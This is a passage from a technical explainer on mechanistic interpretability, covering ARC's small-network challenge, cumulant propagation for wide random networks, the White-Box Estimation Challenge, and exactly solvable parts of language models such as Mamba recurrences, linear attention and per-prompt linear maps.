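|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

After the third number, unit 7 holds 3, which is the distance from the maximum, 5, down to the latest number, 2. Unit 6 holds 1, which is the distance from 3 down to 2. The maximum would be 3 without the 5, so unit 6 calculates a maximum that leaves out the second most recent number. Unit 1 does something similar but leaves out the number before that.

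Such maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For the list 3, 8, 5, the maximum is 8 if we leave out the 3 or the 5, and 5 if we leave out the 8. ARC extended the idea and hand-built a network with 22 hidden units that calculates all ten maxima. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, higher than the trained network's.

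The hand-built network shows that the idea can solve the task, but not that the trained network solves it this way. The trained network has only 16 units, too few to implement the hand-built design, and ARC could not match most of them to units in that design. Eleven of the 16 remain unexplained, and they are hard to study in small groups because most of them have strong connections to many other units.

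Even the five explained units follow their formulas only approximately. ARC has not worked out how large the errors are, and they matter more in units that depend on several others. Anselmi's two-unit adder avoids this problem because its memory has only two meaningful states with a gap between them, so small errors never accumulate. A network that compares arbitrary numbers has no such gaps, so when two numbers are close, a small error can change which one seems larger.

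Because of these problems, ARC cannot calculate the network's accuracy from what it knows. Random sampling is also hard to beat for such a small network. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second. Those runs estimate the accuracy with a precision of about 0.2 percentage points, and a mechanistic method would have to match that with a similar amount of computation. ARC writes that this would be a major research breakthrough and would probably require combining the study of individual units with the use of symmetries in a largely automatic procedure.

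### Attempts at the challenge

ARC invited other researchers to find such a method. In the forum discussion of *AlgZoo*, one commenter found that a simple formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variance in the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and had not studied the other units or worked out how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

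Another commenter, Martin Keane, set all the inputs except the largest two to zero, and the network became perfectly accurate. Keane also found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced the accuracy, so the 11 unexplained units are not just leftovers from training.

With only two non-zero inputs, the on-off pattern of the ReLUs is fairly stable, so Keane could multiply the matrices for successive steps to get one linear formula for each pair of positions. These formulas are simple. When the largest number comes first, three components account for 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores. When the second-largest comes first, one component accounts for 87 to 93 per cent.

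This is a partial solution of the kind described for other ReLU networks. It shows how the network can find the right position but does not yet give the network's accuracy on ordinary lists. Since the network makes no mistakes when the other eight numbers are zero, its mistakes on ordinary lists must depend on those numbers, which the simplified formulas leave out. Another participant asked Keane to turn the analysis into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the observed patterns from the weights. Keane replied with further results on the linear formulas but did not estimate the accuracy.

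ARC's later posts, through about mid-2026, describe estimation methods for random problems and announce a public contest to improve the methods for random networks. They do not report a solution for the 432-parameter network. As far as these posts and the forum discussion show, the challenge was still open then.

### Is the standard too strict?

The commenter who studied four of the units called the result far from complete "by your standards", but it may already be a good explanation by other standards. Someone who knows that units 2 and 4 store the maximum knows something true about the network, even if they can't calculate its accuracy from that. Similarly, a doctor can know how a drug works without being able to calculate from its chemistry what share of patients will recover. One could object that ARC's standard measures only the ability to predict an average, and people want other things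 from an explanation too. They could have an explanation that meets the standard and still not know why the network gave a particular answer to a particular list.

ARC argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very large models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo. If researchers cannot fully understand a network with a few hundred parameters that does one of these tasks, they are unlikely to fully understand a model with billions of parameters that can do all of them.

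The standard is also less strict than it may seem. It allows unproved assumptions, unlike compact proofs, and matching random sampling should be easier than reaching a full understanding in terms of surprise. ARC also does not require that a person be able to read the explanation. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an introduction from outside ARC, welcomes the approach as an attempt to give research on networks' internal mechanisms a clear goal.

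ARC's strongest argument concerns rare failures. A partial explanation can cover nearly all of a network's ordinary behaviour and still miss the unusual interaction that causes a disaster, and random tests will probably miss it too. This is a good reason to test whether an explanation can predict how often something happens, but it is less reasonable to reject an explanation of a single output because it cannot predict an average over millions of others.

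It remains uncertain whether mechanistic estimates will help with rare failures. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internal structure beat simple random sampling, but the best methods that only ran the models on carefully chosen inputs did better still. ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights. In the June 2026 overview, the ARC researcher writes that good examples of using structure in simple models would be a major success, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

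## Average-case solutions for very wide networks

ARC can estimate the average output of some networks with more than 300,000 weights using far less computation than sampling requires, even though it could not calculate the accuracy of its trained network with 432 parameters. The larger networks have random weights, so training has not arranged them to work together in complicated ways. When a unit adds up hundreds of unrelated numbers, their individual differences largely cancel out, and a few averages are enough to describe the total.

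### Sums that follow a bell curve

A single die is equally likely to show any number from 1 to 6, but the total of a hundred dice closely follows a bell curve. According to the central limit theorem, the same is true of almost any sum of many independent numbers, as long as a few of them don't dominate the total. The mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) completely determine a bell curve.

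Each unit in a wide network computes a sum of this kind. In the theories described here, the typical size of a weight is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width (the number of units per layer), so the sum stays about the same size as the network gets wider.

As Wu and colleagues point out, most earlier theory of wide networks describes a typical network by fixing the input and letting the weights vary. To describe a particular network, one can instead fix its weights and vary the input.

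### The onset of chaos

The classic result about typical networks concerns a recurrent network of N units that obey

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j).

This is the equation of the low-rank networks described earlier, except that every weight J_ij is an independent random number with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the coupling strength. In 1988, the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers worked out how these networks behave when N is very large.

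They replaced the N equations with one equation for a typical unit that receives a random signal. Because the signal comes from other typical units, its statistics have to match those of the activity it produces. Let D(τ) be the average product of a unit's values at two moments separated by a time τ, and let C(τ) be the same average for the tanh of those values. The two must satisfy

D(τ) − D″(τ) = g² C(τ),

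where D″ is the second derivative of D. The unit's values at two moments jointly follow a bell curve, so D determines C. This leaves one unknown function, however many units the network has. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory.

The critical value of g is 1. Since |tanh(x)| is never larger than |x|, the signal a unit receives has at most g² times the variance of the activity that produced it. At g = 0.9 that is 81 per cent, so the activity fades to zero. When g is above 1, small activity grows until the tanh limits it. In a very large network, the activity then becomes chaotic. Nearby states separate exponentially, and D(τ) falls towards zero as τ increases, so a unit's present value gives less and less information about its later values. In a network of limited size, the transition at g = 1 is less sharp.

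A single number thus predicts how a network with a million random weights will behave. But the theory averages over all possible networks, and it does not predict the path of any particular unit, which depends on the exact weights and starting state. In late 2025, ARC still had no good way to estimate the average output of one given random recurrent network. ARC expects this to be much harder than for feedforward networks, because a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so unusual structure is more likely to arise.

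### One ReLU layer

For a feedforward network with known weights, the calculation goes through the layers one at a time. Suppose that we know the mean m_j and variance v_j of every unit's output in one layer, over all inputs. The sum that unit i in the next layer computes has the mean

μ = Σ_j w_ij m_j

and, if the outputs are unrelated, the variance

σ² = Σ_j w_ij² v_j.

If the sum follows a bell curve, its average after the ReLU is

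μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

and its average square is

(μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The new variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the calculation for the next layer can start from there.

For example, a sum with mean 0 and variance 1 has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 after the ReLU. If a unit in the second layer receives two such outputs, with weights of 1 and −0.5, its sum has a mean of 0.199 and a variance of 0.426. The formula then gives an average of 0.372 after the ReLU. The true average is 0.323, so the estimate is 15 per cent too high. With only two terms, the sum's distribution is far from a bell curve, since the sum is exactly zero for the quarter of inputs where both ReLUs output zero. The approximation improves as the number of terms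 grows.

Units in the same layer share their inputs, so their sums are slightly correlated. We can account for this by tracking the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two units rise and fall together. To a good approximation, the covariance of two ReLU outputs is the covariance of their sums multiplied by the probability that the first ReLU is on and by the probability that the second is on. For two sums with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the exact value is 0.0258.

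The same shortcut fails for a unit paired with itself. It would give a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU instead of 0.341, and widening the network would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such terms separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, their method no longer matched sampling.

### Cumulants

Means and covariances fully describe a bell curve, but real activity always differs slightly from one. Wu and colleagues measure these differences with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. All cumulants from the third order upwards are zero for a bell curve. The third-order cumulant of a single unit measures how lopsided its distribution is.

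A joint cumulant of three units can measure a relationship that doesn't show up in any pair of them. Suppose two units are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third is their product. Each unit has mean zero, and any two are independent, so their covariance is also zero. But the product of all three is always 1, which makes their joint third-order cumulant 1.

In a wide random network, the higher cumulants become small. The output of the ReLU in the example above has a third-order cumulant of 0.326. If a unit adds up 256 independent such outputs, each weighted by 1/16, the sum has the same variance as a single output, but its third-order cumulant is only 0.02. Ignoring the cumulants above a certain order therefore reduces accuracy only slightly.

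The method, cumulant propagation, starts with inputs that follow a bell curve. At each set of weights, it computes the next layer's cumulants from the current layer's by multiplying and adding, as with the means and variances above. At each activation function, it approximates the new cumulants with the first terms of a series. It finally gives the mean of each output. The result is a mechanistic estimate because the method never runs the network on any input.

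| Highest order tracked | Numbers to track per layer at width 256 | Squared error when a wide network doubles in width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 | Falls to a half |
| 2 | 33,152 | Falls to a quarter |
| 3 | 2.9 million | Falls to an eighth |
| 4 | 186 million | Falls to a sixteenth |

Cumulants of third order and higher have a regularity that lets a program store them much more compactly, just as two lists of numbers can determine all the weights of a low-rank network. This speeds up the calculation by a factor proportional to the width.

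Wu and colleagues proved that sampling needs on the order of n times as much computation as their improved method to reach the same squared error, where n is the width. The theorem holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and a squared error no larger than about 1/n². It also assumes polynomial activation functions, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLUs. Because it leaves out constant factors, the gain at width 256 need not be 256-fold.

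### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer, using five networks for each setting. They compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, or ordinary feedforward networks), the best versions beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. Networks with GELU or tanh units gave similar results.

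These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method was often slower than sampling because much of the program was not written for speed.

Depth was a more serious problem: with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. The squared error seems to grow as the number of layers raised to the power of the highest order tracked, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the squared error by about eight for third-order cumulants. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

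### Rare outputs

The method has its largest advantage over sampling when estimating very small probabilities, where sampling is weakest. Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if the sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the sum exceeds 3, which is tiny in some networks.

Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling usually finds no case of an event that happens once in 570,000 inputs, and when it does find one, it overestimates the probability about a hundredfold. For events this rare, cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30 per cent. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times too low for sampling to estimate. Beyond that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

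Third-order cumulants matter here because a slight asymmetry greatly changes how often extreme values occur. A sum that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 about 1.35 times in 1,000. A third-order cumulant of 0.1 raises this to about 1.9 times, though it hardly changes the average output of a ReLU. Wu and colleagues found that estimates based only on the mean and variance were worse, even when both were accurate.

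This is the kind of result ARC hopes for, but the estimate does not identify the inputs that cause the event or explain any single output. If one input gives an output of 0 and another gives 4, the average of all outputs cannot explain the difference, and the cumulants do not show which units were active for either input. Explaining why an input gave 4 requires examining the calculation for that input.

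### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve these estimates. Contestants in the White-Box Estimation Challenge received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each final unit within a fixed computing budget, and they could use sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledged that its own methods break down in deep networks, but it expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely.

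The warm-up round of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units, and Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of the same width. The budget for each Phase 1 network was 272 billion operations, enough to run it normally about 65,000 times. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variations of sampling tended to do best.

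One successful approach was to choose the inputs carefully. For example, the average of x² over a circle of radius 1 is one half, and four evenly spaced points give exactly that value, while four random points usually don't. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so a formula can handle the input's length and only its direction needs to be chosen carefully. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used a fixed set of 66,048 directions. The entry's score, which combines error and computation, was 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling's.

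*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, explains that the formulas did poorly because any error in one layer's estimated means carries over almost in full to the next, so small errors add up over 32 layers. In one contestant's test of ARC's third-order method, successive doublings of the number of layers multiplied the error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8. With 32 layers the method was also unstable, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory.

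The bell-curve description may be less of a problem than calculating the means and covariances it needs. The updated survey, jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), describes another contestant's experiment that supplied the exact means and covariances at every layer. Formulas that started from these values scored better than a leading published entry based on sampling. In practice, a method has to calculate these values itself, and the formulas lose accuracy in the process.

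Several teams used formulas to improve sampling instead of replacing it. Some used them to find units that are almost always on or off, which need less computation. Others compared the sampled averages with the calculated ones at an early layer, where formulas are still accurate. The difference shows how unrepresentative the sample is, and they used it to correct the final estimate. One team reduced its squared error by 17.6 per cent this way. The same team built an improved cumulant method whose error at layer 32 was 77 per cent lower than that of ARC's third-order version, but still about eight times that of sampling with well-chosen inputs.

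ARC still expected formulas to do better in the long run. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* describes one idea for deep networks, where activity varies mainly along fewer and fewer directions as signals pass through more layers. A program could track those directions precisely and the rest roughly.

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, with 1,024 units in each of 16 layers, to help methods based on cumulants. An early entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave a weight of 0.75 to a formula that tracks covariances and 0.25 to sampling. Such a mixture can be more accurate than either method alone. If their errors are unrelated and sampling's squared error is three times the formula's, these weights give a squared error 25 per cent below the formula's. The entry reports an improvement of 24.85 per cent over its baseline.

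Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes and closed to submissions on 17 October 2026. A participant's forum post gives 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. The organisers' pages give no final ranking, so they do not show whether the networks were wide enough for formulas to win.

### A limit on beating sampling

ARC had also hoped to prove that some mechanistic estimate always beats sampling by at least a small margin. The squared error of sampling after n runs is proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the corresponding sum of its squared errors finite.

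In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that this is wrong. They found methods that achieve it for several random problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, and ARC checked the counterexample in the proof language Lean. The counterexample does not contradict the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling, and ARC considers it only a small setback for that principle.

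The failed conjecture mattered to ARC partly because it might have replaced the informal word "mechanistic" with a precise test. AI systems are much better at searching for methods when they have such a test. The test would have been imperfect even without the counterexample, because sampling with evenly spread inputs often passes it too.

### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation works because the most important departures from a bell curve in a wide random network are the simplest ones. Training can make a complicated departure matter more. Suppose that ten units are 1 or −1 at random, and training has made an eleventh equal to their product. Any ten of the eleven units are independent, so a method that tracks cumulants only up to tenth order would miss the connection. It would estimate that all eleven are −1 once in 2,048 inputs, but this never happens, because the product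 of ten −1s is 1.

Tracking every cumulant up to the eleventh order is not practical, because the number of cumulants grows enormously with the order. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the method "advice" about which complicated departures to track, and having a program update that advice at every training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the starting case and the update would extend the method from each training step to the next. Nobody has yet worked out how to do the update.

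The advice could describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The low-rank networks with added random connections are a simple example of weights that combine structure with randomness. But ARC doubts that this idea works exactly as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights in a way that is practically impossible to reverse, and then base its behaviour on the result. A short description of the weights would then reveal little about what the network does.

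For a similar reason, ARC wants to follow the training process rather than inspect only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to disguise any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, no practical analysis of the weights alone could uncover the structure, but a record of how the structure arose might still make it possible to find.

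ARC has started with a network that has one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. Even here, it does not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work. ARC instead writes the output as a polynomial in the inputs and collects the coefficients during training. The average output depends on an infinite sum of products of these coefficients. In November 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for a faster method for layers that were large but not enormous.

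Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a student network with eight units per layer to imitate a random teacher network with 16. They adjusted the student's weights to reduce a calculated average error instead of the error on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable as the student's weights stop being random.

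## What can be solved inside large language models

Language models are even further from the random networks that statistical methods handle well, because training has adjusted billions of their weights to work together. No known formula gives a large model's output with much less computation than running the model. But researchers have solved certain kinds of layer exactly, and they can rewrite a whole model as a linear formula for one prompt at a time.

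Almost all large language models are transformers, or combine transformer layers with recurrent ones. A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers called an embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to them. After the last layer, a readout turns the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

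Attention, one of the three main operations in a large language model, moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's list of numbers by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, then compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens to get a score for each. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the weighted average of the values. A model has many units that do this, called attention heads, each with its own matrices.

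A feedforward layer (often called an MLP) processes each token's list of numbers separately, using a hidden layer with a curved function. Normalisation divides the numbers in a list by their typical size, which keeps them from growing or shrinking too much.

The softmax, the curved function and the division all prevent a simple formula for the whole model. Each approach in the table avoids them in a different way.

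| What researchers can solve | Largest model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The state of a linear recurrent layer | Any size, but one layer at a time | The nonlinear steps between layers |
| Attention without the softmax | Small networks trained on regression problems | Ordinary attention and ordinary text |
| The long-run movement of tokens under attention | No trained language model | Feedforward layers and weights that differ between layers |
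| The output for one prompt, as a linear map | Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters | Why the map has the values it has |
| The influence of features on one another for one prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is unpublished | Most of attention, and the model's unexplained remainder |

### Linear recurrent layers

Some language models replace attention layers with linear recurrences, which need the same amount of computation for each new token however long the text is. Early designs such as S4 and the linear recurrent unit (LRU) use the same matrix at every step, so their state is a sum of modes. The recurrence's output is then a sum of past inputs with fixed weights.

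Mamba, a design from 2023, makes the recurrence depend on the text. According to *TIDES* (2026), its state matrix is fixed and diagonal, which means that the modes never mix, but the length of each time step depends on the current token. For a single mode with a negative rate a, the update is

h_t = e^(aΔ_t) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t,

where x_t is the input and Δ_t is the length of the step. At every later step, another factor of this kind multiplies the input from step s. Since multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the exact state is

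h_t = Σ_s e^(a(Δ_(s+1) + ... + Δ_t)) Δ_s B_s x_s.

This is easier to read than the long matrix products that input-dependent recurrences generally require. How much of an earlier input remains depends only on the total length of the steps since then.

Mamba calculates each step length as ln(1 + e^z), where z is a weighted sum of the token's numbers plus a constant. With a = −1, the share of the old state that survives the step is 1/(1 + e^z). A token with z = −3 keeps 95 per cent of the old state and one with z = 3 keeps only 5 per cent, so a single token can almost clear a mode's memory.

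Later versions keep this structure. Mamba-2 gives all the modes in a group the same decay rate, which suits the hardware better. Mamba-3 has a complex-valued state, and *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) writes the update as shrinking and rotating that state, then adding the new input. The angles of successive rotations add up, just as the step lengths do.

All these recurrences approximate equations in continuous time. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports that the released code for the first two versions of Mamba used a cruder approximation than the original paper described. Halving the step length cuts the error in a single step to about a quarter with the older rule and to about an eighth with Mamba-3's. These errors don't affect the solution, because the recurrence, not the continuous equation, defines the network.

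Doubling the input does not double the output, because the step lengths depend on the input. This causes little trouble within one layer, since the step lengths are explicit functions of the tokens.

The solution gets more complicated at the second layer, because its step lengths depend on the first layer's output, which has already passed through a readout and further nonlinear functions. The first layer's entire sum therefore appears in the second layer's exponents, and a third layer adds another level of nesting. Hybrid models such as Olmo Hybrid also have attention layers between the recurrent ones. In a model of any size, we can write out the state of each recurrent layer once we know its inputs, but we have to run the layers below to get them. Shikder and colleagues' series, which included the nonlinear function after the recurrence, covered only one layer.

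### Attention as a step of learning

Attention also becomes easier to solve without the softmax. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, so the output for a query q is the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and q. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one such layer can perform a step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, on examples in its prompt.

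Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers, x_i and y_i, followed by a new x whose y is missing. We want to fit a line y = wx. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the slope w by

r Σ_i (y_i − w x_i) x_i,

where r is the learning rate. If w starts at zero, the slope after one step is r Σ y_i x_i, and the prediction for the new x is

Σ_i (r y_i)(x_i x).

Linear attention computes exactly this if the query is x, the keys are the x_i and the values are r y_i. The layer's weights do not change, and the slope exists only as a sum over the prompt.

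The layer can also update the examples, replacing each y_i by the part that the fitted line does not yet explain. The next layer then takes a second step on what remains. With the examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), a rate of 0.2 and a new x of 3, the right answer is 6:

| Layers | Slope | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.84 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 4.70 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 5.96 |

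Each layer multiplies the remaining error by 0.6, so the prediction after t layers is 6(1 − 0.6^t). The number of layers, t, is a variable in this formula, as time is in the solution of a linear recurrent network.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained linear attention layers on many regression problems of this kind. A single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent with a well-chosen learning rate. Deeper trained networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also transformed the inputs in a simple way that made each step more effective. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyses gradient descent steps whose size differs by direction.

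The rate is stored in the trained weights, so it suits only data like the training data. If the examples above were (3, 6) and (−3, −6), the correct slope would be 2, but a rate of 0.2 would give 7.2 after one step, and further steps would move the slope even further from 2.

The name "linear attention" is also slightly misleading, because the output is a product of a value, a key and a query, which all come from the prompt. Doubling every number in the prompt therefore multiplies the output by eight. In general, a second layer can produce products of up to nine numbers from the prompt. So even without the softmax, a deep stack has no short formula unless its weights have a special form like the one above.

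With the softmax restored, the layer can only output a weighted average of the values. If the two examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2) supply the keys and values, ordinary attention gives 2 tanh(x) for the query x. For x = 0.1 this is 0.199, close to the correct 0.2, but for x = 3 it is 1.99 instead of 6. More generally, ordinary attention takes approximately a gradient step, on data with the averages subtracted, only when all the scores are small, because the softmax weights then depend almost linearly on the scores.

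Designers have meanwhile built the learning step into some recurrent layers. The family of layers in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* includes the gated delta network. Its state is a matrix S, and besides letting old content fade, it updates S by adding

β(v − Sk)kᵀ

for each new key k and value v. The difference v − Sk is the error that the stored matrix makes for this key, so the update is a gradient step with rate β. Here the interpretation follows from the design, and no experiment is needed to confirm it. But the update mixes the modes differently for each key, so the solution is again a long matrix product.

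These results explain how a layer can learn from examples without changing its weights, but they do not show that a language model trained on ordinary text uses the same method to learn from examples in a prompt. The keys and values in such a model come from many earlier layers, and nobody has arranged them as pairs of x and y.

### Tokens as particles

Another approach keeps the softmax and simplifies the rest of the transformer. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats each token as a particle and the layers as time. Attention moves each token towards a weighted average of all the tokens, and normalisation keeps the tokens on the surface of a sphere. The paper mainly studies where the tokens end up after a very long time. Under various conditions, they all gather at a single point.

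The case of two tokens on a circle has an exact solution. Let θ be the angle between them, and suppose that the query, key and value matrices leave the tokens unchanged. If each token gives equal weight to itself and the other, the angle obeys dθ/dt = −sin θ, so

tan(θ/2) = tan(θ0/2) e^(−t),

where θ0 is the starting angle. From 90 degrees, the angle falls to 40 degrees at t = 1 and to 6 degrees at t = 3.

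Tokens can move together much more slowly when the softmax strongly favours similar tokens. If we multiply the scores by 10, a token at a right angle to another receives a weight of only about 0.00005, and the angle starts to shrink around 11,000 times more slowly than with equal weights. When there are many tokens, those that start close together can therefore form groups that stay separate for a very long time before they merge. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) describes this slow movement between nearly stable arrangements.

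The long-lasting groups are more relevant to language models than the final state. A useful model has to stop before all tokens reach the same point, because otherwise it would make the same prediction at every position in the text.

Trained models do not meet the assumptions of the clustering theorems. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), from the same group, studies a model that uses the same query, key and value matrices throughout and leaves out multiple heads, feedforward layers and normalisation. Tokens in this model gather near the corners of a many-sided shape or near parallel planes, depending on the matrices. A real transformer typically has 10 to 100 layers, each with different weights, and its feedforward layers can push apart tokens that attention has brought together. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* notes that the simplified models show the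 same qualitative clustering as real networks. This is encouraging, but the clustering in a trained model could have another cause.

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) adds feedforward blocks to the theory. *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers* (2025) lets weights change from layer to layer and covers masked attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. It also identifies a case that can be described explicitly for several kinds of attention, including the ordinary kind. If the tokens follow a bell curve at the start, they continue to follow one.

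A simplified version with one number per token shows why. Suppose a very large number of tokens follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s². A token at x gives each other token at y a weight proportional to e^(kxy). A standard property of bell curves is that the weighted average is then exactly

m + s²kx.

The softmax no longer appears in the equation, and every token moves by an amount that depends linearly on its position. A linear change turns one bell curve into another, so we only need to follow the mean and variance, not every token. If m = 0, k = 0.5 and the value matrix reverses the sign of the average, a variance that starts at 1 is 1/(1 + t) at time t, so the tokens slowly gather at zero.

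This formula solves attention, including its softmax, but only when the tokens form a cloud with a very special shape. An actual sentence has few tokens, and the differences between them carry its meaning. The formula could help explain why tokens in a deep network tend to spread out or collapse, but it does not predict the next word.

### An exact linear map for one prompt

A real language model becomes linear if we fix a prompt and treat certain numbers as constants. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) does this for several families of open-weight models. Every operation in these models has the form A(x) × x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a prompt, records A(x) for each operation, and then holds it fixed.

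For attention, the fixed part is the set of weights after the softmax. The output is then a fixed average of the values, which are themselves linear in the tokens. For normalisation, it is the number by which the list is divided. In the feedforward layers, it is part of the curved function. For example, the Swish function multiplies x by a factor s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 2 this factor is 0.881. If we fix it there, we get:

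| x | Swish | 0.881 × x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 2.1 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 2.86 | 2.64 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.76 |

In the table, the linear version is exact only at x = 2. It also differs from the tangent at that point. The slope of Swish at 2 is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18, while the function's value is 1.76. This is why Golden found that an ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce a model's output, but a "detached" Jacobian, calculated with the chosen parts held constant, did.

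Once every operation is linear, the matrices combine into one matrix for each token. For a prompt with k tokens, the model's final list of numbers is

y = J1 x1 + J2 x2 + ... + Jk xk,

where x1 to xk are the tokens' embeddings. This requires layers that add no constants of their own, which is true of many recent models. In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has about 9.4 million.

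The published version shows the result for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, up to one with 14 billion parameters. With 64-bit numbers, the reconstructed output differed from the real one by less than one part in 10^13, which is within rounding error. The May 2025 version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* covered models up to Llama 3.3 70B, stored with four bits per weight. It reported errors of around one part in a million with 32-bit numbers and one in a thousand with 16-bit numbers. The exactness does not depend on a model's size, but larger models need more computation. For an eight-token prompt, calculating all the matrices took about 20 seconds for the 14-billion-parameter model. An approximate method that finds only the most important directions worked for prompts of up to about 400 tokens.

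The matrices change with the prompt because the attention weights, the divisors and the factors in the feedforward layers all do. In a ReLU network, the corresponding factors can only be 0 or 1, so one formula holds for a whole region of inputs. The factors in these language models vary smoothly, so a formula usually holds at only one point. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian can be extremely different a short distance away. Getting the matrices also requires running the model first, so the method cannot predict an output before it has been calculated.

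### What the matrices contain

Golden used a standard decomposition to find the directions in which each matrix has the largest effect, and translated these directions into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B's top prediction for the next word was "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and the input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with others that had no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, which continued the same prompt with "only", directions with recognizable meanings appeared by about layer 25.

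A few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. Across 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1 would mean that a single direction accounts for all of the matrix's effect.

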